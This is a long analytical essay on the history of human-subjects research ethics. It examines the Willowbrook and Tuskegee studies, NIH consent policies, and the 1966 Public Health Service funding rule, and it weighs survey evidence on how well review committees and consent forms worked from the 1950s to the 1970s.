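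Willowbrook State School, on Staten Island in New York, housed about 5,000 children with intellectual disabilities. New arrivals usually caught hepatitis within six to twelve months. From the mid-1950s the paediatrician Saul Krugman and his colleague Joan Giles studied how to prevent it. In the first trials they gave some residents gamma globulin, a blood product containing antibodies, and compared them with residents who did not receive it. They then moved newly admitted children aged five to ten, whose parents had agreed, into a separate unit. All of these children received gamma globulin, and some also received hepatitis virus by mouth. Krugman and Giles had taken the virus from the faeces of infected patients and chose a dose they expected to cause hepatitis with jaundice in half of those who took it. Later they doubled the dose. Most of the infected children developed enlarged livers,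 and vomiting and loss of appetite usually lasted a few days.

Krugman justified this by arguing that the children would have caught the same strain anyway and that the special unit protected them from the school's other infections, such as dysentery. He said the illness would probably be too mild to notice and would leave them immune, and that he included only children whose parents had given informed consent. He could also point to his earlier vaccine work at the school, where measles had killed 60 children in 1960 but had caused no cases since 1963.

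Stephen Goldby, a critic of Krugman, reported that Krugman and Giles believed their work conformed to the draft code, and that they relied on a section making parents responsible for consenting on a child's behalf. But Goldby found a clause, under the heading of experiments done only to gain knowledge, against using people in mental hospitals at all. Geoffrey Edsall, who defended Krugman, quoted another clause that ruled out children in institutions who were not under the care of relatives, and dismissed it as an example of how badly committees think problems through. The World Medical Association left both clauses out of the Declaration it adopted in 1964.

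So both sides knew the code, and the investigators cited it in their defence. Whether they had broken it depended largely on whether the study counted as treatment. Krugman thought the children benefited, while Goldby thought no child could gain from a deliberate infection. This illustrates Katz's complaint that a short code leaves each reader to interpret it. The draft came out several years after the experiments began, so it could not have guided the original plan.

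Krugman and Giles listed several influential medical boards and committees that had approved the study, and Edsall wrote that distinguished people had examined it repeatedly. One of the boards, the Armed Forces Epidemiological Board, also sponsored the work, so it was not independent in the sense used here.

A reviewer who read only the plan would have seen that the parents consented. The English physician Maurice Pappworth objected to how the doctors obtained that consent. Citing Beecher, he wrote that parents first heard that the overcrowded school was closing to new children, then a week or two later that the hepatitis unit had places for children whose parents agreed to the research. Some parents were desperate for a place. Pappworth also cited a state official's statement that gamma globulin had already cut hepatitis at the school by more than 80 percent, which weakens the claim that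 infection was inevitable. The theologian Paul Ramsey asked why the researchers had not tried to enlist the school's nearly 600 ward attendants, who lived with the same virus and could consent for themselves. A committee with a member like Ramsey might have asked this in 1956, but it might still have approved the study because doctors then valued the results so highly.

### The Tuskegee study

The U.S. Public Health Service began the Tuskegee study in 1932 with about 400 Black men who had syphilis and about 200 who did not. Its doctors told the men they had "bad blood", a local term for several illnesses, and offered them free examinations, meals and burial insurance. The doctors performed painful spinal taps to track the disease and told the men these were treatment. They also kept the men from getting penicillin after it became the standard drug for syphilis in the 1940s. Estimates of how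 many men died of the disease range from 28 to more than 100.

The Public Health Service (PHS) had no rule on consent when the Tuskegee syphilis study began in 1932. The study continued until 1972. During that time, the Nuremberg Code appeared in 1947 and the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), a 1966 PHS policy required consent from the subjects of any research that the agency conducted or funded. In 1967 the PHS required review of research conducted by its own staff, including the doctors in Alabama.

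The agency that ran the study was also writing the rules, so ignorance of them is a poor explanation here. Nor does secrecy explain much, since the investigators published about a dozen papers on the men over the years. Any doctor who read one could see that the patients were going untreated, but very few objected.

Peter Buxtun did the most to stop the study. He interviewed patients with venereal disease for the PHS in San Francisco, and he complained to his superiors in 1966 and again in 1968. In 1969 the part of the agency that ran the study asked a panel of doctors whether to continue it. They mainly considered whether penicillin would help or harm the men, who were by then old, and all but one favoured continuing without treatment. Buxtun eventually took the story to the press, which published it in July 1972, and the government ended the study a few months later.

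The 1969 panel was advisory, and the people responsible for the study chose its members. It considered only whether treatment would help the men now that they were old, which is a reasonable medical question but leaves out whether anyone had told them they had syphilis. Two years after the PHS began to require review, qualified outsiders discussed one of the worst studies in its history and let it continue. This is strong evidence against the idea that any review is better than none, although we can't learn much from one panel about how often review fails.

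### Patients and healthy volunteers at the NIH Clinical Center

The cases so far differ in too many ways to compare easily. The NIH's own research hospital allows something closer to a controlled comparison, because it handled two groups of subjects differently under the same principles and management.

The rules date from November 1953 and survive with NIH's *Organization, Functions and Authority of the Medical Board of the Clinical Center* (1953). If Hale had worked at the Clinical Center and wanted to try her ulcer drug on patients, the procedure would have been roughly as follows.

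1. Hale considers whether the drug departs from accepted practice or involves unusual hazard. The policy covered danger to the patient's health, and also the danger of losing a chance of cure because the doctor delays an established treatment. If other doctors had published papers on the same method without reporting harm, this did not excuse her from submitting her plan.
2. If the drug meets either test, she writes a proposal explaining why the study is necessary, what the animal and human evidence shows, and what could go wrong.
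3. A committee in her institute, one of the disease-based divisions of the NIH, reads it. The committee can recommend approval, with or without changes, or refusal, or it can refer the plan to the hospital's Medical Board. Its advice goes to the institute's director, who set up the committee and is Hale's superior. The NIH expected this step to settle most cases.
4. If a senior official refers the plan further, the Medical Board's Clinical Research Committee examines its science and ethics. Its recommendations go through the Board to the institute and to the director of the NIH, who has the final say.
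5. Hale explains the study to each patient and records the patient's agreement in the chart. If the hazard is unusual, the patient must sign a statement describing the procedure and its dangers.

If Hale had wanted to give the same drug to healthy volunteers, she would have had to send her plan to the Clinical Research Committee, whatever she thought of the hazard. Frankel and *Clinical Bioethics at NIH*, a history of ethics at the agency, both report that all studies of healthy volunteers went to the committee. The November 1953 policy does not mention this rule, so it must have come from another instruction or from custom. According to ACHRE, healthy volunteers also had to consent in writing, and the Center seems to have supervised their consent more closely.

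The policy required group consideration of any "unestablished, nonstandard or unusually hazardous procedure" before it began, whoever the subject was. In practice, somebody first had to recognise a procedure as nonstandard, and for patients that person was usually the doctor who wanted to use it. The two groups therefore differed mostly in who could keep a study from reaching the central committee.

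The distinction between patients and healthy volunteers made sense to doctors at the time. In the late 1940s, according to ACHRE, doctors did not commonly ask patients for consent in ordinary care, and the patient's trust and the doctor's good intentions were supposed to be enough. The American Medical Association's judicial council did not specifically endorse informed consent in treatment until 1981. Healthy volunteers had no illness to treat, so the usual justification for trusting the doctor was missing, and officials worried more about the risk.

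Shannon noticed how often investigators cited earlier use on patients as proof of safety, and then asked about experimental work on patients at each institute. He told Frankel that doctors were using many nonstandard methods of diagnosis and treatment without the review given to research on volunteers.

If Shannon was right, the investigators were going against the spirit of the 1953 policy, which had warned them not to treat earlier use as a reason to skip review. They may not have seen it that way, because a doctor who tries an unusual test on a patient whose disease he is studying can easily think of it as part of the patient's care. This supports Shannon's argument that investigators are poorly placed to judge their own plans, even when they are well-qualified doctors with a written procedure to follow.

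The evidence is weaker than it first looks, though, because it rests largely on Frankel's interviews with Shannon and other officials in the spring of 1971, years after the events. By then Shannon had pushed through the PHS's review requirement, which gave him some reason to remember the earlier arrangement as a failure. Officials may also have misremembered basic facts. Joseph Murtaugh, who had run the NIH's planning office, recalled a growing sense that the "absence of any written guidelines" on experimental drugs and procedures for sick patients had become intolerable. But the 1953 policy did contain written rules for patients, including a signed statement where the hazard was unusual. He may have meant that the rules were too loose, or have forgotten them because so few people used them.

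Frankel gives no figures for how many patients underwent these procedures, how many of the procedures a committee would have stopped, or whether any patients came to harm. ACHRE had trouble finding evidence of how the Center carried out its consent policy, because the rules did not require anything in writing in most cases involving patients. It is also partly true by definition that patients received less scrutiny than volunteers, because the NIH designed the system that way. Shannon also found that nonstandard work on patients was common and that the institutes' committees did not catch it, but this does not show that patients would have fared better if the central committee had seen every plan.

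The two groups also differed in other ways. Patients hoped to get well and depended on their doctors, while the healthy volunteers could leave without losing any treatment. A doctor might have explained less to a patient even if both groups' studies had been reviewed identically. The comparison is fairly good evidence that investigators will use a procedure less when they decide for themselves whether it applies, but much weaker evidence about how review affects subjects.

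### What the cases leave out

Most of these cases had some kind of review, whether by the Secretary of the Army, Willowbrook's approving boards, the Tuskegee panel of 1969 or the Clinical Center's institute committees. Only the Brooklyn injections and the German guidelines of 1931 had no reviewers beyond the investigators and their chiefs. However, the reviewers whose position is clear from the record either answered to someone who wanted the research or could only give advice. Willowbrook is the hardest to classify, because some of its boards may have been fairly independent and anyone who accepts Krugman's defence will think they were right to approve the study. None of these cases therefore tests review that was clearly both independent and binding, but they do show that a committee or a senior official's signature is not much of a safeguard by itself.

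A larger difficulty is that historians write about scandals, so their accounts leave out any department that read the Nuremberg Code and quietly dropped a dangerous study. Suppose that 20 of every 100 departments would mistreat subjects without a code, and that a code cuts this to 10. A historian who studies the scandals in 100 departments with codes would find ten, and may conclude that codes are useless even though the code halved the number of departments that mistreated subjects. To see the benefit, the historian would need to know about the other 90 departments and about similar departments without codes.

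Scandals also tend to involve behaviour that looks terrible in a newspaper. Hurried explanations and risks that doctors played down may have been more common, but hardly anyone recorded them. Even ACHRE, which could search government archives, found only fragments about most of the roughly 4,000 radiation experiments in its database. It thought that most of the experiments used small tracer doses that were unlikely to have caused physical harm, which would make the famous cases atypical. But giving a patient even a harmless dose without consent is wrong, and the surviving records often don't show whether the patient consented.

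The same selection affects the evidence on review. A committee that rejected a dangerous proposal in 1955 probably left at most a line in its minutes, while one that approved such a proposal could be described in textbooks.

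## Surveys of university departments and the funding rule of 1966

A survey can avoid some of this selection, because it reaches departments that drew no public attention as well as notorious ones. In January 1960 the NIH gave the Law-Medicine Research Institute at Boston University a three-year grant to study how American clinical researchers were handling the legal, moral and ethical side of their work. In 1962, fifteen years after the Nuremberg Code, the institute surveyed 86 departments of medicine and received 52 replies.

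### What the departments reported

According to Frankel's summary of the results, nine departments had a procedural document for clinical research, and five more were either writing one or favoured having one. On close reading, only two of the nine documents applied to clinical research in general. Sixteen departments used special consent forms for research.

Because 34 of the 86 departments did not reply, the share that had a document could be as low as 9 of 86, if none of the 34 had one, or as high as 43 of 86, if all of them did.

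| What the department had | Number | Share of the 52 that replied | Lowest possible share of all 86 | Highest possible share of all 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A procedural document | 9 | 17% | 10% | 50% |
| A document, a draft, or a wish for one | 14 | 27% | 16% | 56% |
| A document covering all clinical research | 2 | 4% | 2% | 42% |
| Special consent forms | 16 | 31% | 19% | 58% |

The highest figures are hard to believe because they require every department that did not reply to have had a document, when about five in six of those that replied did not. If the departments that did not reply were half as likely as the others to have one, the share for all 86 would be about 14 percent. If they were twice as likely, it would be about 24 percent. The lower figure seems more plausible, since a department with a document could send a copy, while one without had to admit that it had none. But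 this is a guess, and a department doing risky work may have had its own reasons for not replying.

Seven of the nine departments with a procedural document had one that covered only part of their research. A questionnaire that didn't collect the documents would have counted all nine the same, so the survey's other answers may also overstate what departments had. Frankel mentions no similar check on the sixteen consent forms. Since only nine departments had a procedural document, at least seven of the sixteen used consent forms without one. In such a department, Hale would have a form to give her patients but no written rule on which studies needed it.

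### What a count of documents can show

These figures don't measure conduct, since a department could have worked carefully without a document or ignored a good one. The Law-Medicine Research Institute's *Clinical investigation in medicine* (1963), an anthology with a bibliography of about 500 books and articles, was the largest collection on the subject at the time. Yet Fletcher (1967) wrote in *Human Experimentation* that the literature contained no empirical study of what happens between the people who ask for consent and the people who give it.

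The survey also cannot show change, because there is no comparable survey from 1947. If no department had a procedural document then, the nine documents in 1962 might be an effect of the Nuremberg Code. But the departments might also have copied the Clinical Center's 1953 policy or worried about malpractice suits.

Whatever documents the departments that did not reply had, at least 43 of the 86 departments (half) had no procedural document, and at least 50 (58 percent) had none that covered all their clinical research. So by 1962 the Code had not led university medicine as a whole to write down how to apply it. The survey did not cover smaller hospitals like the one in Brooklyn, which may well have had less in writing.

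Of the 52 departments that replied, 38 did not report having a document, writing one or wanting one. This is roughly what one would expect if many department heads agreed with Beecher that the investigator's judgment was enough.

The Code did not require such a document, so it would be unfair to say the departments failed by its standard. But a department that took the Code's first point seriously would eventually have had to decide what to tell patients, who should tell them and what record to keep, so it is a little surprising that so few had written these decisions down.

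### From a statement of principle to a condition of funding

Around the time of the survey, according to Frankel, NIH officials began looking for a way to ensure that publicly funded experiments got some public screening. Unlike the Nuremberg judges, they could use funding to influence researchers. Fletcher gives the NIH's appropriations for research outside its own laboratories as $545 million in 1965, $604 million in 1966 and $681 million in 1967. In 1966 this outside research took 88 percent of the NIH's research money. The 1953 policy on human subjects applied only inside the Clinical Center, so it covered research that used no more than the remaining 12 percent.

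The National Heart Institute, a division of the NIH, made a first cautious use of this money in March 1965, when it asked applicants' institutions for a statement accepting responsibility for the use of any hazardous procedure in a grant proposal. In July a committee of NIH officials adopted the same basic principles for the other institutes until the PHS had its own policy. The arrangement depended on someone recognising a proposal as hazardous, and the Heart Institute could release the money without the statement.

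In September 1965, Shannon told the National Advisory Health Council why he doubted that investigators could judge their own plans, then gave its members a draft resolution. The passage Frankel quotes states that an investigator's peers must review his judgment and that every institution doing clinical research should make clear arrangements for this, but it does not mention money. If the Council had adopted the draft as written, it would have been another statement of what researchers ought to do, though this one concerned review.

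The members took the draft home to discuss with their own institutions. On 3 December they resolved that the PHS should support research on human beings "only if" colleagues at the investigator's institution reviewed his judgment beforehand. This resolution was narrower than the draft because it left out research that the PHS did not fund, but it was much stronger because it gave institutions a financial reason to comply.

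Shannon told Frankel that it was much better for outside professionals to announce rules that would bind themselves than for federal officials to do it. Wolfle, the Council member who had doubted that national rules could be both general and useful, recalled that some members regretted adding another bureaucratic restriction. They went ahead to protect subjects from occasional lapses and to assure Congress and the public that good practice would always be insisted on. In his view, the government needed more protection than the investigator's own word that his methods were sound.

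### The orders of February and July 1966

William Stewart, who headed the PHS as Surgeon General, set out its funding rule in *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation* (Stewart, 1966). From 8 February 1966, the PHS would not award a new, renewed or continuing grant for research on human beings unless the application described a committee of the investigator's colleagues and explained how it would review his judgment in advance. The committee had to consider the subjects' rights and welfare, the methods of obtaining informed consent, and the risks and potential medical benefits.

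The rule's principles were less detailed than the Nuremberg Code's. They did not define consent, forbid deceit or limit how much risk a subject could run. Stewart told Frankel that officials had had "great debates" about informed consent, and that their lawyers kept pointing out how little legal precedent there was. The officials left each committee to work out what the terms meant.

The first version of the rule caused confusion almost at once. The February order required a separate assurance, meaning a promise to comply, with each grant application. By April, one official reported, the most common mistake was that institutions sent a single assurance covering all their work. On 1 July the PHS changed the rule to require just one assurance from each institution. Once the PHS had accepted it, the institution could refer to it in later applications.

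The July order also widened the policy from research and research training to nearly all PHS grants, with exceptions for such things as construction. It spelled out what an assurance had to contain:

- agreement with the principles of the policy
- a description of how the committee would review plans, and what expertise its members had
- the arrangements for advising investigators and for following a study after it had begun, in particular when the plan changed
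- the means by which the institution would make sure that people followed the committee's advice

Institutions had to keep written records of the reviews and evidence of consent. After 1 November 1966, the PHS would not consider an application for research on human subjects unless it had approved the institution's assurance.

Whether this counts as independent and binding review depends on how strictly one defines those terms. Committee members were not allowed to have a vested interest in the project, but they were the investigator's colleagues, and their institution stood to receive the grant. The PHS chose not to specify who else should sit on a committee. The guide from its parent department, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1971), still allowed an institution to use an existing body such as its board of trustees or medical staff committee.

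The July order also used mixed language about the committee's power, referring to "group review and decision" in one place and to the committee's "advice" in another. A refusal should have stopped the PHS grant, but the order did not prevent the investigator from doing the same study with other money.

The order also contained a sample assurance. An institution could copy the wording, insert its name and sign, although it still had to attach its own policies and a description of its committee. The sample was convenient for a hospital that wanted to look responsible without changing much, but it was also a reasonable thing to give a small hospital that had never reviewed a study.

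Opposition was mild. Shannon recalled that American science was ready for such regulation. Some investigators complained of more red tape, and social psychologists pointed out that certain experiments work only if the subjects are deceived. In December 1966 the PHS replied that the policy did cover behavioural research, but that studies using questionnaires or personality tests might not require subjects to give fully informed consent, or even to know they were taking part. Institutions had to document such cases. The clarification made the rule workable for more kinds of research and gave committees considerable room to excuse investigators from obtaining consent.

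### The certificate for each study

Once a single assurance covered a whole institution, the PHS could no longer tell from it whether a committee would review any particular study. The July order therefore required each application to state that the committee had approved the investigations or would do so.

The PHS soon dropped that sentence. Donald Chalkley, an NIH official, told Frankel that this happened in March 1967 because some institutions insisted the sentence was a bother. Documents reproduced in Stewart's directives give a different date and reason. A memorandum from Ernest Allen, who ran the PHS's outside grant programmes, came with a replacement page dated 24 January 1967. Allen explained that staff already checked that the institution had an accepted assurance when they processed each application, so the application did not need to mention it.

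The January date is probably better, since it comes from the page itself and Chalkley was speaking four years later. Both reasons can be true, because an agency giving way to complaints might well describe the change as removing a duplication. The deletion is the more important change in the January revision. Frankel describes the revision mainly as a statement that the PHS kept the right to object to dangerous studies, but that passage was already in the July order.

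Allen's explanation also does not account for the purpose of the sentence. Suppose Hale applies for a PHS grant in 1968 to study her ulcer drug. Her hospital has an accepted assurance, so the PHS clerk finds the hospital on the list and passes the application on. Hale regards the drug as treatment and has never sent her plan to the committee. The policy still requires a review, but nobody has had to state that one has happened or will happen. A panel of scientists in Washington might notice the problem when it reads the proposal. If it does not, the hospital remains in good standing even though its committee has not heard of the study.

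In July 1968 the department appointed a task force of PHS and NIH officials to review the policy. The revision of 1 May 1969 brought certification back. Chalkley told Frankel that its purpose was to let the PHS be certain an institution had recognised that a proposal involved human subjects. For more than two years before the revision, the PHS had checked that institutions had committees but had mostly trusted them to use the committees. Nobody seems to have recorded how many studies went unreviewed in that time, so any resulting harm is unknown.

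The 1969 revision also gave the fullest account of consent so far. Subjects had to receive a fair explanation of the procedures, benefits, hazards and reasons for the research, and they could withdraw at any time. Most of this was already in the Nuremberg Code. In 1971 the department extended the policy to all its grants and contracts that put people at risk, and required the committee to have "reviewed and approved" each one. Institutions also had to adopt a statement of principles, and the guide listed existing codes they could use, so hospitals that had ignored those codes for twenty years now had a financial reason to adopt one.

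### How far committees spread

Eugene Confrey ran the NIH division that received the assurances. In *PHS Grant-Supported Research With Human Subjects* (1968), he reported that more than 1,000 institutions had sent one by 1 July 1967, less than seventeen months after the first order. The PHS had approved most of them. No institution had refused to accept responsibility, and when an assurance was incomplete, officials wrote back until the institution corrected it.

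The PHS had about 3,000 grantees, but many had grants for construction or health services and did no research on people. Confrey does not say how many did such research, so we cannot work out a compliance rate or conclude that only a third complied. He was also describing his own division's programme, which is a reason for some caution about his cheerful tone, but less about his count of letters received.

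The figure of more than 700 that Katz and colleagues gave in 1973 and Confrey's 1,000 count different things, so they don't show a decline. Katz and colleagues counted only American research institutions with committees. Confrey counted assurances, some of which the PHS had not yet approved, and the policy also applied to foreign grantees.

The number of committees before 1966 is harder to establish. The 1962 survey, as Frankel reports it, covered documents and consent forms and gave no figure for committees. Some did exist, such as the isotope committees and those at the Clinical Center, so the federal rule cannot account for all 700.

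### Comparing a code with a funding condition

A rough comparison is still possible because an assurance was itself a documented procedure, which had to describe who would review plans and how. In 1962, between 10 and 50 percent of university departments of medicine had a procedural document, and the true figure was probably near the bottom of that range. After 1 November 1966, a department that wanted a PHS grant for research on people needed an approved procedure at its institution. Nearly all university departments of medicine probably wanted such grants, since the NIH alone provided about half of all federal support for medical research. If so, the share with a documented procedure must have come close to 100 percent by the end of 1966 or soon after. Even if the share had reached 50 percent in 1962, after fifteen years of the Code, it would have roughly doubled within months of the rule.

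The comparison favors the funding rule in one respect, because the PHS required written procedures and then counted them, while the Code required the subject's consent. Interviews with patients in 1962 and 1967 might have shown a much smaller gap between the Code and the funding rule, or none.

The drug law, the Brooklyn scandal and the Declaration of Helsinki came in the same few years, but they explain the committees less well than they explain any improvement in consent. The drug law dealt with consent, the Declaration did not yet require a committee, and the Food and Drug Administration did not issue its own rules on committee review until 1971. The scandal may have made institutions more willing to accept review, as Shannon's remark about American science being ready suggests. But the November deadline, not the scandal, explains why more than 1,000 institutions sent the government a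 description of their procedures within seventeen months.

The deterrence argument also predicts this. The PHS was certain to notice a missing assurance because it checked for one before considering the application. The penalty was the loss of the grant, and setting up a committee was a small burden by comparison. The same argument gives no reason to expect better behaviour at the bedside, which the PHS did not monitor. Confrey even apologised for the word "surveillance" in the policy and said that officials had not meant institutions to police their staff.

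Confrey saw a role for both codes and conditions. He expected professional societies to go on writing and improving codes, and he thought the PHS's job was to require the administrative steps that would put such standards into effect. He believed that "mere exhortation is limited in utility", and that it was proper for the agency to require adherence. The 1962 survey gives some support to his view. The PHS rule was itself a set of principles with a condition attached, though, and without the earlier codes its three brief requirements might have meant very little to the committees that had to interpret them.

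He wrote that institutions' friendly replies might reflect endorsement or reluctance to put their grants at risk, and that the evidence about the policy's effects was still anecdotal. He was encouraged that hundreds of organisations had sent in elaborate descriptions of their procedures, which he took as a sign of conscientious effort. Some of the descriptions probably did reflect such effort. But the PHS was also copying good plans, with permission, and sending them to institutions that asked for a model, so an elaborate description might show only that an institution had received another institution's plan.

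One finding that Katz and colleagues take from Barber's team is harder to explain by money or appearances alone. About 85 percent of the committees the team surveyed reviewed all clinical research at their institutions, whoever paid for it, although the federal rule covered only federally funded work. NIH officials had hoped for this when they chose a single assurance for each institution. Some administrators may have found one procedure easier to run than two. Even so, a patient in a study funded by a drug company or a charity could benefit from a committee that the institution had created to keep its government grants.

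## Studies of researchers and review committees after 1966

After the 1966 funding rule spread review committees through American research hospitals, sociologists began to study what difference the committees made. They asked researchers which studies they would approve, compared consent forms before and after review, and interviewed some of the people who had signed them.

### Strict and permissive researchers

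Bernard Barber's team did two studies. In the first, reported in *Research on Human Subjects* (Barber, Lally and colleagues, 1973), they asked a nationally representative sample of biomedical research institutions about their review committees. In the second, they questioned about 350 researchers who used human subjects at two medical institutions. These researchers described their own work and also judged invented proposals as if they were sitting on a committee. The invented proposals made answers easier to compare because everyone judged the same risks. But a researcher loses nothing by rejecting an invented study, so he might judge it more strictly than his own. The team's interviews suggested that most researchers behaved well but a significant minority might not.

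The team sorted the answers into a "strict" and a "permissive" pattern, according to how much a researcher cared about informed consent and a favourable balance of risks and benefits. Most were strict. Researchers had a reason to sound careful, so the permissive group was probably at least as large as it looked. The PHS already required committees by then, so some researchers were permissive despite them. Nobody had done similar interviews before 1966, though, so it is unknown whether the committees had made the group smaller.

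Permissive researchers were more likely to be "relative failures" at science, meaning they had pursued discovery with less success than their colleagues. This fits the deterrence account fairly well, because someone whose career is stalling has more to gain from a quick result and is less deterred by a small risk of exposure. But a person who is careless about consent may also be careless about experiments, which could explain the lack of success. The team also found that medical schools and postgraduate programmes taught researchers little about ethics. Some of the permissive answers may therefore have come from people who had hardly thought about the question, which was roughly Beecher's diagnosis.

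Barber and his colleagues thought the committees did a fairly good job. But many important institutions did not meet the conditions under which committees worked best, and the medical schools' committees were not outstanding. The evidence for this part is weaker. The legal scholar Benjamin DuVal, who studied six committees for *The Human Subjects Protection Committee* (1979), pointed out that it rested on estimates by officials, some of whom did not sit on the committee they described. Nobody had told them whether a change requested by a subcommittee, or an answer to a question, counted as a revision. On one of the six committees DuVal studied, members' estimates of how often they demanded changes varied greatly.

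Barber found that committees allowing a formal appeal were more likely to turn down or change a high proportion of proposals. Members may be more willing to say no when someone else can correct them, or a committee that often says no may soon need an appeals procedure. By 1976, when he wrote *The Ethics of Experimentation with Human Subjects* for Scientific American, Barber thought that what was known about investigators' attitudes and practices called for better controls.

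### Subjects who had signed the form

Bradford Gray, another sociologist, studied both a review committee and the people it was supposed to protect. His book *Human Subjects in Medical Experimentation* (1975) draws on one committee's records for the academic year 1969–70. According to DuVal, Gray covered 79 proposals, about 60 percent of those the committee reviewed that year, and excluded psychiatric, paediatric and behavioural research, among other kinds.

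Gray also interviewed 51 women who had taken part in a study of a drug for inducing labour. All of them had signed a consent form, but 20 (39 percent) did not know until the interview that they had been research subjects. Many of the others did not know something important, such as the possible hazards or that they could have refused.

This may have happened because a woman who comes to hospital to give birth expects her doctors to give her drugs and papers to sign, so the form didn't seem unusual. Some of the women may have heard an explanation and not taken it in. Either way, an inspector who checked the files would have found 51 signatures and no sign of a problem.

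This was one study in one hospital, so 39 percent is not an estimate for American research as a whole. Labour is also a bad time to ask someone for a careful decision. But committee approval and a signed form together had not ensured that the women knew they were research subjects.

### The National Commission's survey

In 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, whose tasks included examining review committees. Gray joined its staff. The Commission hired the Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan to conduct a much larger study, and the findings appear in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978).

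The Michigan researchers chose 61 institutions from the more than 420 that had a general assurance covering all their work. They studied research the committees had reviewed between July 1974 and June 1975, and interviewed about 3,900 people, including more than 800 committee members and almost 1,000 subjects or people who had consented for them; most of the rest were investigators. The sample has some flaws. According to DuVal, the original list had 67 institutions, 11 of them picked because they seemed unusual. Nine could not or would not take part, and the researchers found substitutes for only three. Institutions with poor committees had more reason to decline, so the results may make committees look slightly better than they were.

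The committees changed or asked questions about more than half of the proposals, and they wanted changes to do with consent in a quarter of all cases. They also changed the scientific design, the choice of subjects, the risks or the protection of confidentiality, but each of these in only 3 to 4 percent of proposals. Only 6 percent of the biomedical researchers said that a committee had ever turned down one of their proposals.

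The Michigan researchers then read the consent forms. They checked each one for six things that federal rules asked for, and only 18 percent of the forms were complete or nearly so. The commonest gaps were these:

| What the form did not mention | Share of forms |
|---|---|
| Whether the subject would benefit | 45% |
| Risks | 30% |
| Purpose of the research | 23% |
| Freedom to withdraw | 22% |
| Procedures | 10% |

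Some of these omissions were harmless. A questionnaire may carry no risk worth mentioning, and someone who gives a single blood sample has little time to withdraw. But for 70 percent of the forms that did not mention risk, the investigator had told the interviewers that there was at least a slight chance of minor harm. About one form in five therefore left out a risk the investigator knew about. In projects with an experimental element, about 60 percent of the forms did not use a word like "experiment" or "research", which may help to explain Gray's result. No more than 15 percent of the forms were as easy to read as Time magazine.

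Committees had reviewed all of these forms. The researchers compared the version each investigator submitted with the version the committee approved. On average, the approved forms were no more complete and no easier to read, even when the committee had insisted on changes. Committees were also no more likely to return a vague, incomplete form for revision than a good one.

This is probably the most damaging evidence against committees from the period, because they focused most of their effort on consent. But the comparison leaves out any improvements investigators made before submitting. Suppose Hale would have included only two of the six items in her form if nobody were going to read it. Because she knows the committee will, she includes four, and the committee approves the form unchanged. Comparing the submitted and approved forms shows no effect, although review has doubled the number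 of items.

There is some sign that this happened. The committees that changed forms most often also received more complete forms before making changes, and according to DuVal, investigators with more experience of committees tended to submit better proposals. But institutions whose researchers wrote good forms might also have attracted demanding committee members. The effect can't have been very large for most investigators, because 82 percent of forms still fell well short.

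Committees also changed the paperwork but rarely the way investigators obtained consent. They changed when or where the investigator asked for consent, who asked, or whether a witness was present in fewer than 1 percent of studies. The lawyer on Hale's invented committee who wanted an outside doctor to talk to the patients would have been rare in 1975. In medical schools and hospitals, almost half of the projects involving patients used the investigator's own patients.

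The findings on physical harm were better. Investigators reported harm to a subject in 3 percent of projects, and it was usually trivial or temporary. Five subjects died in three cancer studies, two of which included subjects who were already close to death. Investigators expected their subjects to benefit in 34 percent of the projects they considered free of risk and in 80 percent of those in the riskiest group. The Commission counted this difference in the committees' favour. However, the investigators estimated both the risks and the benefits, and committees rarely altered the risks of a study, so the difference may only reflect what doctors chose to propose.

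The subjects were mostly content. Of those interviewed, 98 percent said they had taken part voluntarily, though 13 percent had unexpected difficulties and about one in ten had not understood that they were in "research". Gray's figure for this lack of understanding was 39 percent, but the way subjects were recruited explains a good deal of the gap. Investigators first had to agree to send their subjects a letter saying that someone wanted to interview them about their experience in research, and only people who sent back a postcard took part. A woman who, like the twenty in Gray's study, had not known she was a subject would have found out from the letter, and might have thrown it away.

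### After approval

In 1973, the panel that investigated the Tuskegee study (Katz and colleagues) called prior review an important advance and wanted to keep it, but considered the federal system only a "qualified success". The panel complained of consent in form only, vague standards, and committees that had too many jobs and often neglected studies after approving them. The rules for outside researchers required "continuing review" without defining it. The rules for the PHS's own staff did not require it and left investigators to report problems themselves.

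That gap was important for a study like Tuskegee. The biggest change in the men's situation came when penicillin became available, years after the study began, and a committee that had read only the original plan would never have considered it. The panel's members were critics who based their verdict on a close reading of the rules and relied on Barber's interviews for evidence about researchers. They did not measure how often neglect of this kind did harm.

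The Commission's survey later found that more than a third of committees had at some time sent someone to observe a study in progress, and that half of those, or about one in six of all committees, did so routinely. Only half of the committees had any policy on reporting injuries. More than 80 percent of members thought it likely or certain that they would hear about research that had skipped review or departed from the approved plan, and a quarter of the committees had heard of such research in the previous year. We can't know how many cases they didn't hear about, so it is hard to judge whether the members' confidence was justified.

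When committees found such cases, they made the investigator submit the study for review or told the institution's managers. The federal government did much less. Its staff made about 30 to 40 visits a year to institutions while negotiating assurances, at a time when 534 institutions held general assurances. Its regulations, issued in May 1974, let it end a grant for non-compliance, but it had never done so by the time of the Commission's report. A later presidential commission found that until 1981 neither the Department of Health and Human Services nor its predecessors had punished any investigator for misconduct in research on people that they funded (*Protection of Human Subjects*, published by the department in 1982).

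For about fifteen years after the funding rule, the funder was unlikely to punish an individual researcher who broke it, which may be one reason why consent was still poor in institutions that had set up committees. Few serious cases may have reached the department, and the presidential commission did say that reports of misconduct were infrequent. But committees found unreviewed or altered research every year, and some of it presumably called for a stronger response than a request for the paperwork.

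### How independent the members were

Shannon had wanted an investigator's peers to judge his plans because the investigator was too close to his own work. The peers could also be close to the research, since half of all committee members in the Commission's sample were biomedical scientists and another 21 percent were behavioural scientists. Every committee had at least one member from outside the institution, as the rules required.

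Some members who were officially outsiders had personal ties to others on the committee. One told DuVal that she had joined because she was the chairman's neighbour. Another knew two of the committee's doctors personally, and one of them had treated her for years. At another institution DuVal studied, a departmental committee screened proposals first. One member, who said "We were able to do our own policing," could remember the departmental committee sending only one proposal to the main committee.

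The Michigan researchers found almost no connection between who sat on a committee and how it scored on any of their measures. This is weaker evidence against the idea that varied membership helps committees work better than it seems, because, as DuVal noted, every committee in the sample already had at least three of the five kinds of member the researchers counted. The sample included no committee made up only of the investigator's colleagues and none controlled by outsiders.

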